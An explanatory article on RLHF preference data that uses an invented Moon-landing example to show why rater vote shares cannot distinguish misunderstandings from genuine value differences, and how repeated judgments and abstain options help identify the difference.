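# Separating rater misunderstanding from genuine value differences in preference data

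## Pairwise preference data and what a choice can mean

Pairwise preference data record which of two outputs a person chose, usually two answers to the same prompt. AI companies use them to train language models towards the answers people like better, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who make the choices are raters, also called annotators, labelers or evaluators.

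Raters often disagree. Sometimes a rater in the minority has missed or misread something, and sometimes that rater has understood everything but wants something different from the others. The vote looks the same either way, and researchers have begun to ask what assumptions or further data would distinguish the two cases.

### How developers collect choices

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual training in three stages. First, developers take a language model that has already learned to predict text and train it on example answers that people wrote. Next, they show raters pairs of the model's answers and use the raters' choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Then they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty that keeps it close to the version it started from. Some newer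 methods skip the separate reward model but use the same comparisons. Comparisons are popular because picking the better of two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one.

Professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the developer and a data vendor first agree on written instructions, which are often intricate and full of corner cases. The data then arrive in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, and half a million dollars counts as a small contract. A rater typically sees a conversation with two candidate answers, A and B, and marks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie. For training, developers usually reduce the rater's mark to a single bit that records which answer was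 chosen.

A rater's choice shows only which of two answers they preferred, so the chosen answer may still be wrong. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgments of many chatbots, in which someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the longer answer, which was also correct. The rater may have known that or may have just liked its manner, and the choice doesn't show the reason. Outsiders usually cannot check what raters were asked to do, either. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it.

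### From a 40% vote to a score

In an invented example, a parent asks a chatbot to explain the first Moon landing to a nine-year-old. Answer F is clear and warm but dates the landing to 1968 instead of 1969, an error that is easy to miss. Answer C is plain and correct. The instructions ask raters to choose the more helpful answer, and 40% of them choose F.

To turn such votes into scores, developers use the random-utility model from economics. Each option has some value to the person choosing, who picks the one with the higher value. That value is the sum of a systematic part, which the analyst models, and a random part. The systematic parts, r(F) and r(C), become the scores in the reward model, and the random parts are e(F) and e(C). A rater chooses C when r(C) + e(C) is larger than r(F) + e(F).

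How often that happens depends on the distribution of the random parts. If they are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the answer is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(C chosen over F) = exp(r(C)) / [exp(r(C)) + exp(r(F))]

Equivalently, the log odds of choosing C equal r(C) − r(F). *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo in 1929, who wrote of "playing strengths", and to Bradley and Terry in 1952.

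With 60 votes for C and 40 for F, the odds of C are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.405. So C scores 0.405 higher than F. Training arrives at this number by searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For these 100 votes it maximizes 60 × ln(p) + 40 × ln(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of C, and the maximum lies at p = 0.6. (A real reward model fits a great many pairs at once with shared parameters, so it will not match every single vote share exactly.)

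The random part has a misleading name. The documentation of the statistics package Stata describes it as the unobserved components of utility, meaning whatever the analyst has no record of. This includes a momentary lapse, a failure to notice the wrong year, and a lasting fondness for warm prose. A large part of it is what the 2023 paper *Distributional Preference Learning* calls "hidden context", which is any information that affects raters' choices but that the reward model does not receive.

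### Five ways to end up voting for F

A rater may miss the error because she reads quickly and overlooks the year, or because she believes that 1968 is right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "fluent wrong answer is preferred" among the common errors in preference data, and includes fact-checking and expert labels among the remedies.

A rater who misreads the instructions can cast the same vote. He might assume that this batch is about tone because last week's was, or he might read the scale backwards. If a 1 on the form means "F is much better" and he takes it for a low mark for F, he records a strong vote for the answer he likes less, and he may do this consistently all week.

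Random error, by contrast, is variation in one rater's answers to the same question that reflects no stable misunderstanding or preference. It can come from a slip of the finger or a moment's inattention. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a PRISM rater who scored the same answer, which merely repeated the user's prompt, 1 out of 100 on one occasion and 47 on another. They suspect that the 47 came from careless reading.

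Some raters have no opinion and answer because the form requires it. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and Philip Converse documented them in 1964 with political questions that people answered almost at random from one interview to the next. Ghafouri and colleagues report a rater who scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A rater who makes a random error has an opinion but records it wrongly, whereas this rater may have had no opinion to record. The distinction is not always clear. Another rater scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time. The reply can seem balanced or evasive, and the rater may have formed a new opinion each time from whichever thought came first.

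Finally, a rater may see the error and still prefer F because he thinks that a nine-year-old who enjoys the story will remember it, and that the parent can correct the year.

### Misunderstandings and value differences

A misunderstanding occurs when a rater misses or misinterprets something relevant to the choice, whether in the outputs, the instructions or the consequences. For example, a rater might overlook an incorrect year in an output or read the scale backwards. A rater's informed preference is the choice they would make if they understood everything relevant to the comparison. A value difference is a difference between raters' informed preferences, and it can be larger or smaller than the difference between their votes.

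An invented example shows why the definitions depend on informed preferences and not just on who noticed the error. Suppose that 40 of 100 raters vote for F, and that 30 of those 40 missed the error while 10 saw it. When the 30 are told the right year, 18 switch to C and 12 stay with F. If none of the C voters would switch, 22 of the 100 raters prefer F once informed. Misunderstanding therefore decided only 18 of the 30 votes cast by raters who missed the error. An analyst who threw out all 30 would be left with 10 votes for F out of 70, about 14%, and would underestimate the 22% who prefer the warmer answer once informed.

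The word "helpful" in the instructions is a harder case. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Suppose one rater reads it as informative and chooses C, while another reads it as supportive and chooses F. Ghafouri and colleagues would say that the two raters answered different questions, so their choices don't show a difference in preferences, and the developer should write a better question. But they also observe that helpfulness involves tradeoffs, which raters weigh differently according to their values. On that view, a rater who reads "helpful" as "supportive" is already making a judgment about what a child needs from an answer.

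Whether the second rater has misunderstood depends on the instructions. If they define "helpful" as "informative" on page four and she skipped that page, she has misunderstood. If they leave the word undefined, she has overlooked nothing, and her reading at least partly reflects her values. A rater can also both misunderstand the instructions and disagree with them. Once someone shows her page four, she may vote for C but still think that a chatbot for children ought to answer like F. Her vote would then follow the developer's definition, and the data would not record her own view of what a good answer is.

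### What each case calls for

A misunderstanding calls for correction, so the developer can point out the year, rewrite the instructions, or rely more on raters who check facts. Raters who then switch to C would presumably be glad of it. When raters differ in values, there is no mistake to correct, and the developer can either represent both views, for example with a system that adapts to the user, or decide openly whose view prevails. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly hold that personalization may suit real differences in values, while differences in interpretation call for a better survey instrument.

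A developer who mistakes a missed error for a preference will build a chatbot that gives wrong dates to people who would object if they knew. The opposite mistake is to treat the rater who reasoned that a parent could fix the error as careless, and to overrule a considered view in the name of quality control. Fact-checking, the remedy in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is right for raters who missed the wrong year and would care about it, but it would change nothing for someone who had already seen the error and discounted it.

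The standard reward model averages the choices without settling the decision, so C leads by 0.405 whatever the 40% had in mind. More elaborate methods can have the same problem. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that a method designed for diverse preferences can still collapse several acceptable answers into one target at the end. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that anonymous forced choices alone, however many are collected, cannot in general show whether a developer should smooth disagreement away, personalize, or go back and ask again.

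### What unlimited data would settle

Results of this kind concern identification, a concept from econometrics. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) explains that a quantity is identified if unlimited data of the kind at hand, which would eliminate sampling error, and a model's assumptions together leave only one possible value for it. In the Moon-landing case, unlimited votes would reveal the exact share for F. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that share identifies the gap between the two scores but not the scores themselves, because scores of 0.405 and 0 fit exactly as well as 10.405 and 10.

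Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they predict exactly the same data, as those two pairs of scores do, and no amount of such data can distinguish them. The ambiguity is harmless here because only the gap between the scores matters for ranking the answers, but in other cases it often isn't. Lewbel recounts how Philip Wright noticed in 1915 that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which oddly sloped upwards, was really a supply curve. Buyers and sellers jointly determine prices and quantities, much as what a rater understood and what the rater wants jointly determine a vote.

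Collecting more votes reduces only sampling error. The margin of error on the 40% share is about ten percentage points with 100 votes and about a tenth of a point with a million. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, stresses that identification problems remain however large the sample grows, and that they are often the main difficulty.

Data partially identify a quantity when they narrow it to a range. If 40% of raters voted for F, the share of all raters who missed the error and voted for F could be anything from 0 to 40%. If interviews established that at least 15% of all raters saw the error and voted for F anyway, the range would shrink to between 0 and 25%. Manski argues for reporting such ranges and warns against the temptation to reach a single number through assumptions that nobody can defend. Here, that would mean assuming that raters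 vote for F only when they miss the error, which would put the share at exactly 40% without any new evidence.

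## Why vote shares alone fit both explanations

The 40% vote for F adds together the choices of raters who missed the wrong year and the choices of raters who saw it. Let m be the share of raters who miss the error, g the share of those raters who choose F, and v the share who choose F among raters who see the error. The overall share is then a weighted average:

P(F) = m·g + (1 − m)·v

The votes fix the left-hand side at 0.4 and leave three unknowns on the right. If nobody misses the error (m = 0), then v must be 0.4, and the raters disagree about what makes a good answer. But m = 0.5, g = 0.8 and v = 0 also give 0.4. With these values, half the raters overlook the year, most of those raters choose F, and every rater who notices the error rejects F. A mixture of the two explanations also fits. If m = 0.5, g = 0.6 and v = 0.2, then 30 of every 100 raters vote for F without having seen the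 error, and 10 see it and vote for F anyway.

Both explanations predict the same vote shares, so collecting more votes on the same pair can't distinguish them. Votes on other pairs don't help by themselves either, because each new pair adds only one vote share but has its own values of m, g and v.

The equation even allows m = 0.5, g = 0.2 and v = 0.6, where F is more popular among the raters who spotted the mistake. These values are hard to believe, but they fit the votes perfectly, so an analyst who rules them out is relying on an assumption about people.

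### If a quarter of the raters missed the error

Suppose the developer learns that m = 0.25 but doesn't know g. Rearranging the equation gives v = (0.4 − 0.25g) / 0.75, where g can be anything from 0 to 1. Of every 100 raters, 25 missed the error and 40 chose F. If all 25 who missed the error chose F, the other 75 cast 15 of the 40 votes for F, and v is 15/75, or 0.20. If none of the 25 chose F, the other 75 cast all 40 votes, and v is 40/75, or about 0.53.

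The developer may care more about the share of all raters who would choose F if informed. If the wrong year is the only thing a rater could miss, the 75 who saw it have already made an informed choice. Between 15 and 40 of them chose F. The other 25 might all reject F once told about the error, or all choose it. So the informed share could be as low as 15 in 100 or as high as 40 + 25 = 65 in 100.

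The range for the informed share, 0.15 to 0.65, is wider than the range for v, 0.20 to 0.53, because it includes 25 people whose informed choices nobody has observed. Their votes are in the data, but they voted believing that the date was fine.

Both ranges follow from a general result by the econometricians Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*. The working paper behind it, *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (1992), starts from an observed share Q and a known upper limit λ on the fraction of erroneous records, without knowledge of which records are erroneous. The share among the error-free records then lies between (Q − λ)/(1 − λ) and Q/(1 − λ), and the share in the whole population lies between Q − λ and Q + λ, with both ranges cut off at 0 and 1. These ranges can't be narrowed without further information,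 and they can be too wide to be useful. If up to 40% of raters may have missed the error, both ranges for F reach down to 0, and at 60% both run from 0 to 1.

Horowitz and Manski also give a condition under which the narrower range applies to everyone. In what they call contaminated sampling, errors occur independently of the true values, so those values have the same distribution in records with errors as in the rest. For the Moon landing, this means that raters who missed the mistake in the year have the same informed preferences, on average, as raters who saw it. That is doubtful, because people who care about accuracy are presumably more likely to check a date, so the 25 who missed the mistake may include a larger share of people who wouldn't mind it. Without independence, the sampling is "corrupted" and the wider range applies.

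Further assumptions narrow the range for the informed share. In the survey *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, Molinari (2020) describes the practice of starting with the data alone and then reporting what each added assumption contributes. With m = 0.25, that might look like this:

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Share who would choose F if informed |
|---|---|
| None beyond m = 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.65 |
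| Nobody who chose C would switch to F on learning that F has the wrong year | 0.15 to 0.40 |
| Raters who missed the error have the same informed preferences as those who saw it | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| Everyone who missed the error chose F | exactly 0.20 |

The assumption about switching seems safe and halves the original range. The last assumption gives a single number, but it is almost certainly false, since some people would have preferred C's plain style whatever the date. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, calls this tradeoff the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", which says that inferences become less credible as their assumptions get stronger.

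### Splitting behaviour into goals and planning

Vote shares combine many people's choices, but even one rater's choices across every possible comparison would not be enough to infer her preferences without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which concerns inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer what someone wants from what they do. They assume the observer already knows the person's policy, π, which specifies what she does in every situation, so watching her for longer would add nothing.

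Armstrong and Mindermann split a person's policy π into two parts. A reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation and represents her goals. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy and contains all her skill, biases and false beliefs. The pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π. For a rater, R would represent her informed preferences, and p would include whatever makes her overlook a year or read a scale backwards.

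"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner (a map from reward functions to policies) produces π from that reward function. To see this, let p be the planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π. A rater's complete voting record is therefore compatible with wanting accurate answers, inaccurate answers, or answers with an even number of words.

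An AI system that tries to act on her behalf may therefore have high regret, which is the gap between the best result achievable under her true reward function and the result the system gets. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a theorem about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever the system does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst possible regret. Every reward function fits her behaviour, so the system cannot rule that one out.

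### Why simplicity may not help

Scientists deal with this kind of problem all the time. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and they pick a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising claim is that simplicity doesn't solve the problem here. They measure the complexity of a pair (p, R) by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Then they construct three absurd pairs that score very well on this measure:

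- An indifferent planner, which outputs π regardless, with a reward of zero for everything. The rater wants nothing and votes as she does by reflex.
- A greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else. She wanted to vote for F, wrong year included, and has never made a mistake in her life.
- The greedy pair with both signs flipped, so that the planner picks the action with the lowest reward and everything she does has a reward of −1. She detests every vote she casts and casts it anyway.

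For any compatible pair, applying p to R generates the policy, so no such pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. Each of the absurd pairs consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, such as a loop that finds the largest number in a list, so all three are close to the minimum length.

If a sensible pair of planner p and reward function R fits the rater's behaviour, so does (−p, −R), where −p is a planner that responds to any reward function as p would to its negative. Flipping the signs again adds only a few lines to the program, so a preference for short programs barely distinguishes a rater's goals from their exact opposites.

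These results require a "reasonable" programming language, one in which such operations take little code. Without that restriction, someone could invent a language in which the right answer has the code "0". Counting running time as well as code length doesn't help much, since the reflex pair runs about as fast as the policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is longer than the absurd ones. Their arguments are mostly qualitative. A sensible pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a complete account would have to include that difference. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and the same person may change her mind when the question is worded differently.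 The sensible pair therefore seems to contain information that the behaviour doesn't.

But these arguments mainly show that the sensible pair is long, not that it is longer than the shortest program that reproduces the behaviour. The shortest program for a rater's votes may compute what she wants and then apply her habits of inattention. The absurd pairs would then have to contain that same program plus a few extra lines, so the sensible pair would be shorter. Nobody has shown that human behaviour works this way, and the margin over the sign-flipped pair would be small and could depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal, but their argument that the simplest explanation gives the wrong goal deserves less confidence because it depends partly on a conjecture.

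### What a few assumptions can recover

Nobody seriously believes that a rater hates all her own votes, and two bits of information would be enough to exclude the three absurd pairs. More ordinary ambiguities are harder to remove. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, whose hand loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the cards. These goals are exact opposites, but each explains the call when combined with a suitable belief.

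An obvious test is to see what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this evidence would settle the matter in practice, but only because observers already assume a great deal about other people. These "normative assumptions", as they call them, are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Here, for example, the observer assumes that learning Bob's cards changes what Alice believes but not what she wants. A developer who tells a rater the right year and watches whether she switches to C needs the same assumption.

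The follow-up post *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning* says that probably only a few assumptions are needed, though maybe more than some optimists think. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Köszegi and Rabin, 2008) gives an example in which two assumptions are enough to identify a mistaken belief from a choice. Someone is offered a bet on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads pays a dollar with probability 0.55, and a correct bet on tails pays a dollar with probability 0.45. If she likes money, and likes it equally whichever way the coin lands, she must think tails more likely if she bets on it.

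Now suppose she treats tails as more likely after six heads in a row, and heads as more likely after six tails. She seems to believe in the gambler's fallacy, that the other side is "due". An analyst who knows this can use her other choices to infer which fruit she prefers. If she asks for blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads after six heads, and does the reverse after six tails, then she prefers blueberries, because each time she asks for them on the outcome she thinks more likely. An analyst could instead suppose that she just enjoys betting on a change, but would then learn nothing about her taste in fruit.

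This works only if her preferences don't depend on the coin and her mistake carries over from money to fruit. Köszegi and Rabin reply to purists that even standard economics, which assumes that people choose correctly, needs assumptions that choices can't test. Their example is a person who always picks cake over a painful death, but would be happiest if someone imposed the death on her without giving her a choice. Choices can't rule this out, because any offer that might test it would give her a choice.

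A bet could similarly reveal that a rater believes the Moon landing took place in 1968, but not how much she minds a wrong date. To learn that, the analyst would need choices she made without the false belief, and a reason to think her priorities were the same when she made them.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader assumption called resource rationality, under which many apparent irrationalities result from people making sensible use of limited time, attention and memory. For example, a rater with forty comparisons to finish may not check the dates because doing so takes too long. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that building such limits into a model may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, and that choices made after longer thought should count for more. The assumption makes the absurd pairs implausible, since a person who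 uses her time well would not spend it defeating her own goals.

It is less clear that resource rationality would separate the two explanations of a vote for F. A rater might skip the date because she cares little about dates or because checking takes her a lot of effort. Resource rationality is consistent with both, so an analyst would need to know how much effort checking takes her to tell which applies. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered a version that treats biases as good solutions to the problems our ancestors faced. They judged it extremely difficult to apply and objected that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

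### Learning biases from data

If nobody can list every human bias in advance, perhaps a machine could learn the biases along with the goals. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated agents on 14-by-14 grids where some squares gave rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping onto a neighbouring square. Each type also had a version that chose with some randomness. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate how the agents planned and used it to infer their rewards from their moves.

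They knew about Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem and added assumptions to get around it. They assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar situations. This excludes a planner that behaves arbitrarily in each new grid, but not an agent that consistently pursues the opposite of what it wants. So they also assumed either that they knew what the agent wanted in some of the grids or that the agent was close to optimal. To use the assumption that the agent was close to optimal, they first trained the network on perfect planners and then adjusted it to the biased ones.

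Shah and colleagues scored each method by the share of the maximum reward a perfect planner could collect using the inferred goals. Treating every agent as optimal gave 67% on average. Assuming Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are more likely but not certain, gave 80%. Learning the planner gave about 90% when some goals were known and about 86% when the network started from near-optimal planning.

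When they removed the near-optimal start and knew none of the goals, the score fell to about zero. Yet in new grids with the walls moved, the network trained this way predicted 72% of the optimal agents' moves, compared with 64% for the version with the near-optimal start. The theorem gives reason to expect this, since a model can predict behaviour well while getting the goals entirely wrong. Judging a reward model by how accurately it predicts raters' choices can therefore be misleading.

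The learned planners also lost some accuracy because the neural network planned only approximately. When the agent was optimal, they recovered about 87% of the reward, compared with 98% for an exact model of planning. But the exact model recovered only 9% when the agent was otherwise rational but chose with some randomness. Shah and colleagues, who tested no real people, concluded that developers would need a middle ground between learning biases and assuming known ones for the foreseeable future.

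An earlier alternative was to specify the possible biases in advance. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a model that infers preferences, false beliefs and biases together from an agent's moves on a grid. A few moves often fit several explanations, and the model then estimated how plausible each one was. The model can only infer biases that the researchers included.

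A known bias can even make choices more informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), an agent can reach either of two rewards only by risking a fall into a hole. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward it prefers, so an observer learns nothing about that preference. An over-optimistic agent heads for the reward it values more. An observer who knows about the optimism can infer the preference, but one who assumes the agent is rational might conclude that it doesn't mind the hole.

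For raters, the assumptions in Shah and colleagues' experiment would mean that someone who overlooks dates in one comparison tends to overlook them in others. They would also mean either that she mostly votes for what she wants or that the developer already knows what she wants in some comparisons. The developer might know this when the instructions leave no room for taste. But the developer can use a rater's habit of overlooking dates only if the records show which votes came from the same person, and the anonymous votes in Saravanan, Salla and Kota's theorem don't show this.

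## What repeated judgments and abstentions reveal

A developer who records which rater cast each vote can show that rater the same two answers again a week later. The developer can also add a button for raters who don't want to choose. Saravanan and colleagues work out exactly what each addition identifies.

### Three quantities behind one vote share

Saravanan and colleagues suppose each rater has a "type", which covers everything about them that stays the same from one occasion to the next. Given a pair of answers, a rater of a given type may prefer one, prefer the other, or have no strict preference, each with some probability. Having no strict preference includes ties, refusals and a sense that the two answers can't be compared.

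Score a preference for F as +1, a preference for C as −1, and no preference as 0. A rater's lean, m, is the average of these scores over many imagined occasions. Someone who always prefers F has m = 1, and someone who prefers F on 40% of occasions and C on the other 60% has m = 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Three numbers then describe the comparison:

- Average preference, μ, is the mean of m across raters.
- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of m across raters.
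- Non-binary mass, α, is the share of responses that express no strict preference.

If the form requires a choice, raters with no preference have to pick something, and the model assumes that they toss a fair coin. The share for F is then (1 + μ)/2, so a 40% share means that μ = −0.2. The theorem is that anonymous forced choices fix μ and leave α and τ free within these limits:

0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ|

0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

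For the Moon-landing answers, α can be anything from 0 to 0.8, and τ anything from 0 to 0.96 − α.

The limits on α and τ follow from a limit on how far each rater can lean. Someone who has no preference on 30% of occasions can lean by at most 0.7 towards either answer. In general, |m| ≤ 1 − a, where a is the rater's rate of having no preference. Averaging this over raters gives the limit on α. Since m lies between −1 and 1, m² ≤ |m|, so the mean of m², which equals τ + μ², is at most 1 − α. This gives the limit on τ.

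To prove that every combination within the limits is possible, Saravanan and colleagues construct two populations with the same μ and α. In one, all raters are alike, so τ is 0. In the other, each rater gives the same response every time, so τ is at its maximum. Mixing the two populations produces every value of τ in between.

Here are three populations that would all give F 40% of the votes:

| Raters | τ | α | Raters who switch when asked again |
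|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses F with probability 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 48% |
| 40% always choose F and 60% always choose C | 0.96 | 0 | 0% |
| 20% always choose C and 80% have no preference | 0.16 | 0.8 | 40% |

A statistical test that uses only anonymous votes to tell two of these populations apart has at least a 50% chance of error for one of them, no better than tossing a coin.

### Asking the same rater twice

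Let Y₁ and Y₂ be one rater's votes on two occasions, scored +1 for F and −1 for C. Assume that the rater's type fixes the probabilities and that chance operates afresh each time. For a rater with lean m, each vote averages m, and because the votes are independent, their product averages m². Taking the mean over all raters gives E[Y₁Y₂] = μ² + τ, and therefore

τ = E[Y₁Y₂] − μ²

The right-hand side is the covariance of the two votes. It is 0 when a rater's first vote doesn't help to predict the second.

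The same result is easier to use as a difference between two rates of disagreement. Two raters disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2, which is 48% here. A rater disagrees with their own earlier vote with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2, so the difference is τ/2. If 20% of raters switch when asked again, then τ = 2 × (0.48 − 0.20) = 0.56. A single vote has a variance of 0.96, so lasting differences between raters account for about 58% of it.

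About 250 raters voting twice would be enough to estimate this τ with a standard error of roughly 0.05, given a good estimate of μ. Few developers would pay for 250 repeats of one comparison, but they could estimate the average τ by averaging the two rates of disagreement over thousands of comparisons, each with only a few votes.

### Letting raters decline to choose

With an abstain button, the share of raters who press it is α, and the share who choose F minus the share who choose C is μ. Abstentions can separate cases that repeated votes can't. If all raters are torn and choose F half the time, half of them will switch on a second vote. Half will also switch if nobody has a preference and everyone tosses a coin, but in that case everyone would press the button. Abstentions alone don't identify τ, since nobody in the first two rows of the table would abstain.

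The result assumes that raters press the button whenever they have no preference and at no other time. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding a "don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of answers, and note that people without an opinion may answer anyway to seem cooperative or informed. They advise developers not to penalize raters who say they are unsure. Even without a penalty, a rater who is certain that the landing was in 1968 has no reason to abstain.

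The assumption that raters with no preference choose by flipping a fair coin also matters. Suppose that F gets 40% of the votes, and that 20% of raters have no preference and, when forced to choose, click on whichever answer seems friendlier. They all vote for F, so only 20% of raters actually prefer F, while 60% prefer C. If they had all voted for C instead, 40% would prefer each answer. Saravanan and colleagues show that when the developer doesn't know how such raters choose, forced votes no longer identify even the average preference.

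With separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare", developers could measure how often raters choose each one. By repeating questions that have an abstain button, they could also learn whether the same people abstain each time and whether those people lean towards one answer when they do choose.

### A rule for smoothing, personalizing or asking again

Saravanan and colleagues turn these estimates into a decision rule, with one threshold for α and another for τ. If α is above its threshold, the developer should collect richer feedback or hold off on using the comparison. If α is low and τ is high, the developer should personalize. If both are low, the disagreement is mostly chance and the developer can average it out. The rule checks α first because asking again is the cautious option.

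The number of votes needed for a guarantee depends on Γ, the smallest distance between a true value and its threshold. For one comparison with Γ = 0.1 and at most a 5% chance of a wrong decision, the formulas require about 61,000 ordinary votes, 15,000 pairs of repeated votes and 960 votes with an abstain button. These are worst-case figures, and far smaller samples worked in simulation.

A simulation tested 360 comparisons, 120 for each of three correct actions: personalizing, asking again, and treating disagreement as noise. All three groups had the same set of average preferences, so ordinary votes couldn't distinguish them. Each comparison had 512 ordinary votes, plus between 2 and 64 repeated judgments and between 2 and 64 judgments in which raters could abstain. A rule based on ordinary votes did no better than chance. Using repeated judgments identified the comparisons that called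 for personalization but misclassified those that called for asking again as noise. Using abstentions identified the comparisons to ask about again but couldn't separate noise from lasting disagreement. Only using both reliably recovered all three actions. The simulated raters followed the model's assumptions exactly, so the results check the algebra, not how people behave. The true values, 0.02 or 0.35, were also comfortably far from the thresholds of 0.15.

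### A stable misreading looks like a stable value

Suppose that 40% of raters always choose F. τ is 0.96 whether they do so because they value warmth or because they believe the landing was in 1968, however often the developer repeats the question. Saravanan and colleagues state this limit. A rater's type includes both lasting values and how the rater interprets the task, and τ doesn't show which of them produced the disagreement. Their rule would recommend personalization in both cases.

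Some misunderstandings leave τ at 0. Suppose that every rater misses the error in the year half the time, chooses F on 80% of those occasions, and always chooses C after noticing the error. F again gets 40% of the votes, but τ is 0, even though every vote for F depends on a missed error. The rule recommends averaging, which correctly ranks C above F, but the score gap of 0.405 still understates how strongly informed raters favour C.

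Repeats therefore separate lasting causes of disagreement from passing ones, which is not the same as separating value differences from misunderstandings. A low τ means that raters' first votes barely predict their second, which is evidence against lasting value differences as the cause of the split. Such differences might still appear once everyone had noticed the error.

### Memory, learning and fatigue

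The formula for τ requires a rater's two votes to be independent given the rater's type. Raters who remember their first vote can violate this condition. Suppose everyone initially chooses F with probability 0.4, but half the raters remember their first vote and repeat it to be consistent. Then 24% of raters switch instead of 48%, and the formula gives τ = 0.48 when the true value is 0.

Learning pushes the estimate the other way. Suppose that 40% of raters always choose F because they have the wrong date in mind, and half of them learn the right date before the second round. Then 20% of all raters switch, and comparing that with the first round's 48% disagreement gives τ = 0.56 instead of 0.96. But under the model's assumptions, about as many raters should switch from C to F as from F to C. Here all the switches are from F to C, which suggests that the assumptions have failed and perhaps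 that the raters had misunderstood something.

A tired rater who overlooks the year the second time may switch from C to F, which makes a stable preference look unstable. But if the rater casts both votes on the same afternoon while tired, they may overlook the year twice, and a temporary lapse will look like a lasting trait.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, in a different session if possible and otherwise after at least 20 other items. For research datasets, they suggest a gap of one to two weeks. With a longer gap, raters are less likely to remember their first answers but have more time to learn, so no interval removes both problems.

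*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this kind, in which ten participants judged pairs of chatbot answers and then judged them again three days later with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, with a margin of error of at least ten percentage points. Choices originally marked "slightly better" had low consistency, so the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test their models. This made the data cleaner, but it could also remove close calls such as F against C, where raters have to weigh warmth against accuracy.

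### Unstable answers and missing opinions

Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, looked for non-attitudes by comparing the answers the same Americans gave to repeated questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. He argued that if the people whose answers varied almost at random had just held unusual beliefs of their own, their answers would have been stable. The same reasoning leads from a covariance near 0 to a τ near 0.

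Unstable answers can have causes other than non-attitudes. *The Difference between Attitudes and Nonattitudes in the Mass Public* describes a rival explanation, that people have real attitudes but survey questions measure them badly. Ghafouri and colleagues add a third possibility from psychology, that people construct a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Someone who chooses option F in three contexts out of four may have a weak but real preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a random-utility model can represent it sensibly. But the same model would also assign a preference to someone who has none.

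### Inconsistent scores in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable judgments in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. In the dataset from *PluriHarms* (2026), raters in the United States scored how harmful prompts were. Both datasets contain scores instead of pairwise choices, so the results don't translate directly into a value of τ.

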